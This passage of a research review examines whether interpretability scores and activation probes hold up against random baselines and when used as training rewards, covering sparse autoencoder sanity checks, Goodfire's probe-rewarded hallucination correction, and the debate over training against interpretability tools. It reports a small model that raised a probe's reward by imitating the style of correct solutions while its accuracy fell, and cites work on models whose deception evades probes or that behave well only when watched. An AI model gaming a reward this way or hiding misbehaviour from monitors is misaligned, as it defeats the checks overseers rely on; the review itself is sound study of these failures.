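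*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics indicated that a dead salmon was responding to social emotions. It notes that even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of random networks, and argues that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

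Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at its random starting value. In another, they let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to the starting value at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, 0 at right angles). The rest of the SAE learned as usual.

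One of their tests is causal editing. In the sentence "Paris is in France", for example, the researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". The edit works if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same. The table shows results for one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

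| | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of variance in the activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Detecting a concept from the single best feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions were kept near random. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

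The conclusion is fair for the description scores but less convincing for causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail on the intended fact and leave all the others alone. Fixed random directions score 0.55, barely better than no edit, while the trained SAE scores well above that. The directions kept "near random" also have more freedom than the term implies. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows only 0.31, the causal editing score fell to 0.68, still much better than no edit.

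Concept detection has a different weakness. The test uses whichever of the SAE's 73,728 features best matches the concept, and with so many to choose from, some will match by chance. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it happens before anyone has trained anything on the score.

### Testing features by intervention

Another approach is to change a feature and see what the model does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) compares a feature's input score, which reflects the text that activates it, with its output score, which reflects how activating it changes the model's next token. One feature had a high input score of 0.82 because it responded to tokens like "_primary". Activating it strongly made the model write "school" over and over. Features with high output scores steered the text better, even if their input scores were low.

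*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is closer to a case of selection, because its AI agents searched sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for features that represent a given concept. Several agents found features that separated texts with the concept from texts without it almost perfectly, but very few of those features could reliably steer the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows mathematically that a score based on activity ranks features by association, which doesn't determine how much editing them will change the output.

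The difference doesn't always matter in practice. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that removing the output score from a method for choosing features hardly affected how well the chosen features steered the model.

Tests that intervene on a network's activations can also give a good result for a network that cannot do the task. To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, researchers sometimes map its activations to the algorithm's variables, then swap activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that some mapping always passes this test. In its experiments, flexible enough mappings passed even on networks that did not solve the task, because the mappings themselves performed the computation that the test credits to the network.

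### Concept annotations and stable features

Some newer measures do distinguish trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from random baselines. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures on an image model, and its TAPAScore dropped to nearly 0 for both an untrained SAE and random activations. Two common measures hardly changed, and a third, CKNNA, went up for the untrained SAE.

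Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, instead checked whether retraining an SAE from a different random start produces the same features. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing features that almost always reappeared harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many that almost never did. Gerasimov and colleagues point out that even random networks can yield plausible descriptions, so a feature that looks interpretable may not reappear in another run.

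Selecting for this kind of stability worked on a small scale. The researchers pooled features from many runs and built new SAEs from the most stable ones. After brief further training, these SAEs reproduced the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs, and much better than SAEs built from the least stable features.

Stability would still be easy to fake. If every run started from the same random directions and kept them fixed, as in one of Korznikov's baselines, every feature would reappear in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this because each of their original SAEs started from different directions, which could change during training.

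### Using a score as a training target

A developer might reward a language model for its fuzzing score, hoping to make it easier to understand. In the sample from Heap and colleagues, the trained model's average score fell from 0.92 in the earlier layers to 0.79 in the later ones, while its features became less tied to single tokens. The reward would therefore favour later layers that behaved more like the earlier ones, or like those of a random network. The model might become easier to describe by giving up its more abstract features. Rewarding its predictions too, as Schossau and colleagues rewarded block-catching, would limit this loss.

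A score that random networks can match is unsafe as a training target, because training can raise or maintain it without adding any ability. Neural complexity has the same problem in Polyworld, where agents bred at random ended up with more of it than agents that had to survive.

Passing the comparison is weaker evidence. Heap and colleagues found features with both high token entropy and high fuzzing scores only in the trained model, and a developer could reward that combination. A feature that is active on every capitalized word would qualify, because it covers thousands of tokens and is easy to describe, but it may contribute almost nothing to the model's predictions. Training could fill a layer with features like this, although random weights seldom produce them.

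Testing a measure on random networks shows how they score without training, but optimisation searches for the highest-scoring networks, however rare they are. In the maze experiments, Φ passed this comparison easily because populations without selection had almost none, but a hand-built grid of XOR gates can have arbitrarily high Φ. Similarly, a probe that correctly detects a concept in a trained model and finds nothing in a random one could become unreliable once a developer rewards the model for what the probe detects.

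## Language models trained on signals read from their own activations

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were fact. Training a model to stop is difficult because someone has to find the errors first. A program can check arithmetic, but checking a biography means looking up every name and date. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire instead looked for errors with probes, which are small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations. They expected a model's activations to contain information about whether a claim was true, even when the model stated something false.

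### From a doubtful claim to a reward

The team worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with about 12 billion parameters. To get labels for the probes, they had Gemma answer about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, then picked out the checkable claims in each answer and looked them up. It found support for 65% of about five million claims and no support for 23%, which the team counted as hallucinations. The rest remained undecided. An average answer made 65 claims, about 15 of them hallucinated.

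Training then has four steps:

1. One probe marks where each claim in Gemma's answer begins and ends.
2. Another estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. Gemma decides whether to keep, retract or correct a flagged claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A separate probe for corrections, or one for retractions, estimates the probability that the passage has dealt with the error. This estimate is the basis of the reward.

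In an answer about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model began to describe a raid on a logging operation. It then corrected itself, writing that there had been no such raid and that the court case involved the government seizing company records.

Before training, Gemma was poor at dealing with false claims. When given claims that Gemini had found to be false, it kept 39% of them, and only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. Its retractions succeeded 69% of the time, since a retraction only has to identify the error, not supply the truth. Training could therefore have produced a model that retracted everything. To prevent this, the team limited the reward for a retraction to about two thirds of the reward for a correction, and added a penalty that grew whenever retractions exceeded 40% of the total.

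The penalty took a while to work. After 60 training steps, the model correctly retracted half of the false claims the probe flagged but fixed fewer than 3%, which was worse than before training. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

### A frozen reader and two other scores

The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes each passage the trained model writes, not the activations of the trained model itself. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its activations alone. The wheeled robots were similar in that only their actual wheel speeds counted.

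The text could still mislead the probes, so the team multiplied the probe score by scores for legibility and relevance, much as Schossau and colleagues multiplied a brain measure by task performance. The frozen Gemma produced both scores through its written answers to questions about the passage. A vague or irrelevant passage scored zero overall, however high its probe score, and an unreadable one scored −0.2. Training also penalised the model when its word probabilities moved too far from those of a recent earlier version of itself.

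Computing the rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check the same passages would have cost at least $344,000 in web searches.

### Where the 58% comes from

The trained model, run with its probes, hallucinated 58% less than the original. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 passages and the probes chose which one to use. The table gives averages over three repetitions on questions the team had kept out of training.

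| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the 58% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model, with corrections and retractions placed in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| The same, not counting the false claims it resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Running the trained model without the probes would give only the 10 points. The 35 points come from how a correction changes the rest of the answer. Once the model corrects an early mistake, later claims no longer build on it, and the model may also become more careful in general.

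Much of this effect doesn't depend on the training. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, placing corrections in the original model's text already removes about 25% of its false claims. Counting the claims it resolves as well, the original model reaches about 31%, so reinforcement learning accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 points. The team also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the graded examples used for the probes, which gave 39%, but the model by itself hallucinated as often as before.

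The last row of the table includes both the 3.1 false claims per answer that the model resolved and the 0.9 true ones that it retracted or "corrected", which the calculation counts as new errors. About one in seven of the probe's flags is wrong. The untrained model kept between 29% and 44% of the wrongly flagged true claims, but the trained model kept almost none. This was predictable because the reward had no term for rightly keeping a claim.

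In about 3% of answers, these mistakes ruined the rest of the text. Later in the Silverthorne answer, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case, then alternated between discussing it and retracting what it had written.

### Checks for over-optimisation

A model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims overall. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it hadn't learned to do this. With corrections in the text, the number fell to 59.1. At the model's usual error rate, making four fewer claims would account for about one of the six false claims that the corrections removed.

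Prasad and colleagues also checked whether the training had made the model worse at other tasks. On ten standard benchmarks, the largest fall was two percentage points, on a test of general knowledge. Gemini compared 999 pairs of answers without being told which model had written them, and chose the trained model's answer in 508.

As another check, the team used the probes to choose among passages written by the untrained model. With one passage per flagged claim, the model resolved 17% of the false claims. When the probes chose from 256, it resolved 34%, and the rate was still rising with the number of passages. If the highest probe scores had gone to passages that only looked like good corrections, the rate would have levelled off or fallen. When Gemma chose by rating its own passages in words, it resolved only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, the team trained a model on such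 ratings, and it hallucinated more.

Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and judged the results, which is the weak point of these tests. If training had taught the model to write things that Gemini wrongly accepts, the tests would have counted them as successes. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

They also found that the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The model resolved 55% of the flagged false claims whether the probes chose passages by reading its activations or the frozen copy's. The probe that flags claims caught 61% of the trained model's false claims and 62% of the original's.

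Goodfire's results show that the probes were still usable after 360 steps of training on the text, though Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change this. Goodfire concludes that "changing behavior turns out to be far easier than changing representations", but the experiment doesn't really compare the two, because a change in the trained model's representations could not raise its reward unless it also changed the text.

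### An accurate probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, reports a much worse result with a probe for correct answers. The half-billion-parameter model solved Countdown arithmetic puzzles, which require using each given number exactly once. The probe read the model's activations at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it ranked the correct one higher 98% of the time.

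Using the probe only to pick the best of 16 finished solutions raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. The researchers then made the probe's score the whole reward. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average mark from an exact checker fell from 0.57 to 0.32. On held-out puzzles, the accuracy of the model's first answers dropped from 55% to 24%.

The probe had apparently learned to recognise a style. In the solutions used to fit it, stylistic features such as the phrases "step by step" and "this works" correlated with correct answers (0.32). In a second run, starting from a less capable model, every solution had at least three such features by the end, compared with 15% after ordinary training, and the correlation fell to 0.03. Asked to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46, the model introduced its solution as a step-by-step analysis and answered (97 − 11) − (46 −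 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. The collapse did not occur when the researchers multiplied the probe's score by the checker's.

The two projects differ in too many ways to say why one succeeded. Yeung and Ramaswamy used a far smaller model and a simpler probe, and they did not score legibility or relevance. They also had a frozen copy read the solutions, but they replaced it each round with the latest version of the model, so the probe's inputs could change during training. Their probe's high accuracy on existing text was not enough to make it a safe training target.

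The probe's design can matter too. In early experiments for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), simple probes became unreliable as the model's responses grew longer during training, so the researchers switched to a type that depends less on length.

### Choosing what a dataset teaches

Probes can also help before training starts. Developers often finish a language model by training it on pairs of responses, one of which people or another model preferred. The preferred responses may be more accurate, but they may also be more flattering or have more bullet points, and the model learns all of these traits together. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, June 2026) uses sparse autoencoder features to list the concepts that separate preferred from rejected responses. A developer can then decide which of them the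 model should learn.

Their reasoning starts from a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty for moving away from the original model:

new probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a correct answer in a cheerful or a plain style. If the data reward cheerfulness by an extra 0.2 and β is 0.1, the cheerful version becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the plain one, and the model is cheerful 88% of the time. Bhalla and colleagues describe four ways to avoid this:

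- Subtract a cheerfulness score, read from the model's activations, from the reward. If the score is 1 for the cheerful version and 0 for the plain one, subtracting 0.2 times the score makes them equally likely again.
- Push the model's activations towards cheerfulness during training. The model is then already cheerful, so the data have little cheerfulness left to teach, and the developer removes the push afterwards.
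- Ask for cheerfulness in the prompt during training, and leave the request out later.
- Remove the examples, or the words within them, in which cheerfulness explains the preference.

The researchers tested these four methods on Llama-3.1-8B by planting five traits, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence, in the responses to 5% of the training prompts. All four could substantially reduce the planted traits, though removing words was less reliable for broad traits. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the traits, but in Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, they first had to find the unwanted concepts. They found that training on Dolci made it easier to persuade a model to break its safety rules.

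Subtracting a score from the reward has the same weakness as any reward based on a probe, because training could favour kinds of cheerfulness that the score misses. Pushing the activations or changing the prompt doesn't reward the model for a lower reading, so neither creates an incentive to evade the score, but both still depend on having identified the concept correctly.

Goodfire calls this "not fighting" gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns maths from text written in pirate slang. Deleting the direction that represents pirate slang from each update eventually fails, because training on the data still rewards pirate slang, so the model learns another way to represent it.

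### Does training on internals spoil the instrument?

Goodfire's essay set off a dispute in February 2026. *goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) asked whether the company was using "The Most Forbidden Technique", the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's 2025 name for training an AI on what interpretability tools detect. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's final output, because developers need the tools to detect misbehaviour and training on a tool teaches the model to defeat it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same objection in 2022, arguing that penalising detectable bad thoughts partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

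Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on activations. Some goals may also be much easier to specify using activations. For example, if one model behaves well only because it is being watched, a reward based on behaviour would score it the same as a model that behaves equally well for other reasons.

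The best reply to Nanda is that developers have nothing left to check if a model's activations become unreliable. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check its activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces a comment by Bronson Schoen, who adds that AI companies tend to assume a useful method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. A company might therefore adopt a probe that seemed to have fixed a fault, without an independent test to confirm the fix.

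Nanda answers that interpretability is a collection of tools, and that training on one may leave the others intact. Nanda also trusts no existing lie detector for language models, and so doubts that these tools are good enough yet to serve as the final check. On this view, a ban would protect tools that may not work and prevent research that might improve them. Nanda still considers some methods riskier than others. After training on a frozen probe, developers can probably fit a new probe to the finished model. But if they refit the probe every 100 steps and keep training on it, the result may be a model that no probe can read.

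According to the post, training also tends to take the easiest route to a reward, so a probe only has to be harder to mislead than the desired behaviour is to learn. This helps to explain the different results with probes. Retracting a doubtful claim was easy for Gemma. Solving Countdown puzzles was hard for a model with half a billion parameters, but imitating the style of a good solution was easy.

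Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about the straightforward version of the technique in language models, but argues for an exception in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Human compassion seems to work through a kind of internal reading, since people feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes thinks the reading stays reliable because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the bad feeling changes what a person wants while their beliefs about the friend still follow the evidence. A reward based on internals could therefore be safe if it did not update the part of the system that the probe reads.

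Byrnes later weakened this claim in a footnote. Even with that separation, if the system finds by chance a plan that the probe wrongly rates as good, the reward will make it repeat the plan. The brain's version isn't fully reliable either, because people can avoid thinking about suffering that would upset them.

The frozen Gemma meets Byrnes's condition in one sense, because the reward never changes the copy that the probes read. But that copy's activations show how the original model responds to a passage, not what the trained model was computing when it wrote the passage. This hardly matters for factual accuracy, which can be judged from the passage alone. A frozen copy would be less useful for Nanda's example of a model that behaves well only because it is being watched, since that model could write the same text as one that behaves well regardless.

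Others think the harm depends on how shallow the signal is. A signal is shallow if a model can change it without changing how it solves the task, as the Countdown model did when it adopted a style. If the signal were part of a computation the model needs, the model would have to damage its own abilities to hide the signal. It is hard to show that a particular signal is part of such a computation, and anyone who wants to train on one should have a reason to expect it to last longer under training than the fault it detects.

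Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that penalising a language model in training when a probe detects deception can produce either an honest model or one whose deception the probe misses.

### Keeping some tools for testing

Both sides could accept using some tools for training and reserving others for testing. Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, during training, and slower, more flexible ones to examine the model thoroughly before release. The company admits that if all the tools rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts, they could all fail on a model that no longer fits it.

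*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an example by Matt MacDermott that shows the value of keeping a test out of training. Suppose 10 of every 100 models that developers might train have the intended aims, and a test passes 90% of these good models and 10% of the bad ones. If the developers discard every model that fails, they keep nine good models and nine bad ones, so the share of good models rises from 10% to 50%. If they instead train the models to pass the test, and a model can easily learn to pass without becoming good, nearly all 100 will pass and the share will stay at about 10%.

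Using Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe only to choose among finished solutions raised accuracy, but using it as a training reward lowered accuracy. However, developers who keep adjusting their methods until a model passes a test are also selecting for passing it, though more slowly than if they trained on it directly.

### How a probe differs from Φ

Probes and complexity measures can both become unreliable when used as targets, as Goodhart's law describes. The Countdown model's style raised its probe score much as spinning raised neural complexity in Polyworld.

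Researchers fit a probe to labelled examples of a concept, but they don't fit Φ to anything. If a probe for accuracy gives a false sentence a high score, it has made a mistake. Someone can look up the fact, add the sentence to the labelled examples and fit a better probe. When a grid of XOR gates has a Φ of 1,000, there is no mistake to correct, because the grid has the property that Φ measures. An experimenter who wanted to select for ability would have to choose another measure.

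The labels also bring the target closer to what the developer wants. A probe for factual accuracy may be unreliable, but accuracy is the goal, whereas integration is at best something that capable brains tend to have. But a probe inherits the errors in its labels and may not work on text unlike the labelled examples. Φ needs no labels, so in principle an experimenter can calculate it for any network, including one that has learned nothing.

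R falls between the two, because the four facts that Marstaller and colleagues chose to describe the animat's world worked much like labels.

There is no equivalent of the frozen copy for Φ. A developer can send a passage of text to another model for grading because the passage is what the developer wants to improve. An animat's Φ is a property of its own wiring, which evolution changes, so measuring a frozen ancestor would reveal nothing about the wiring of its descendants.
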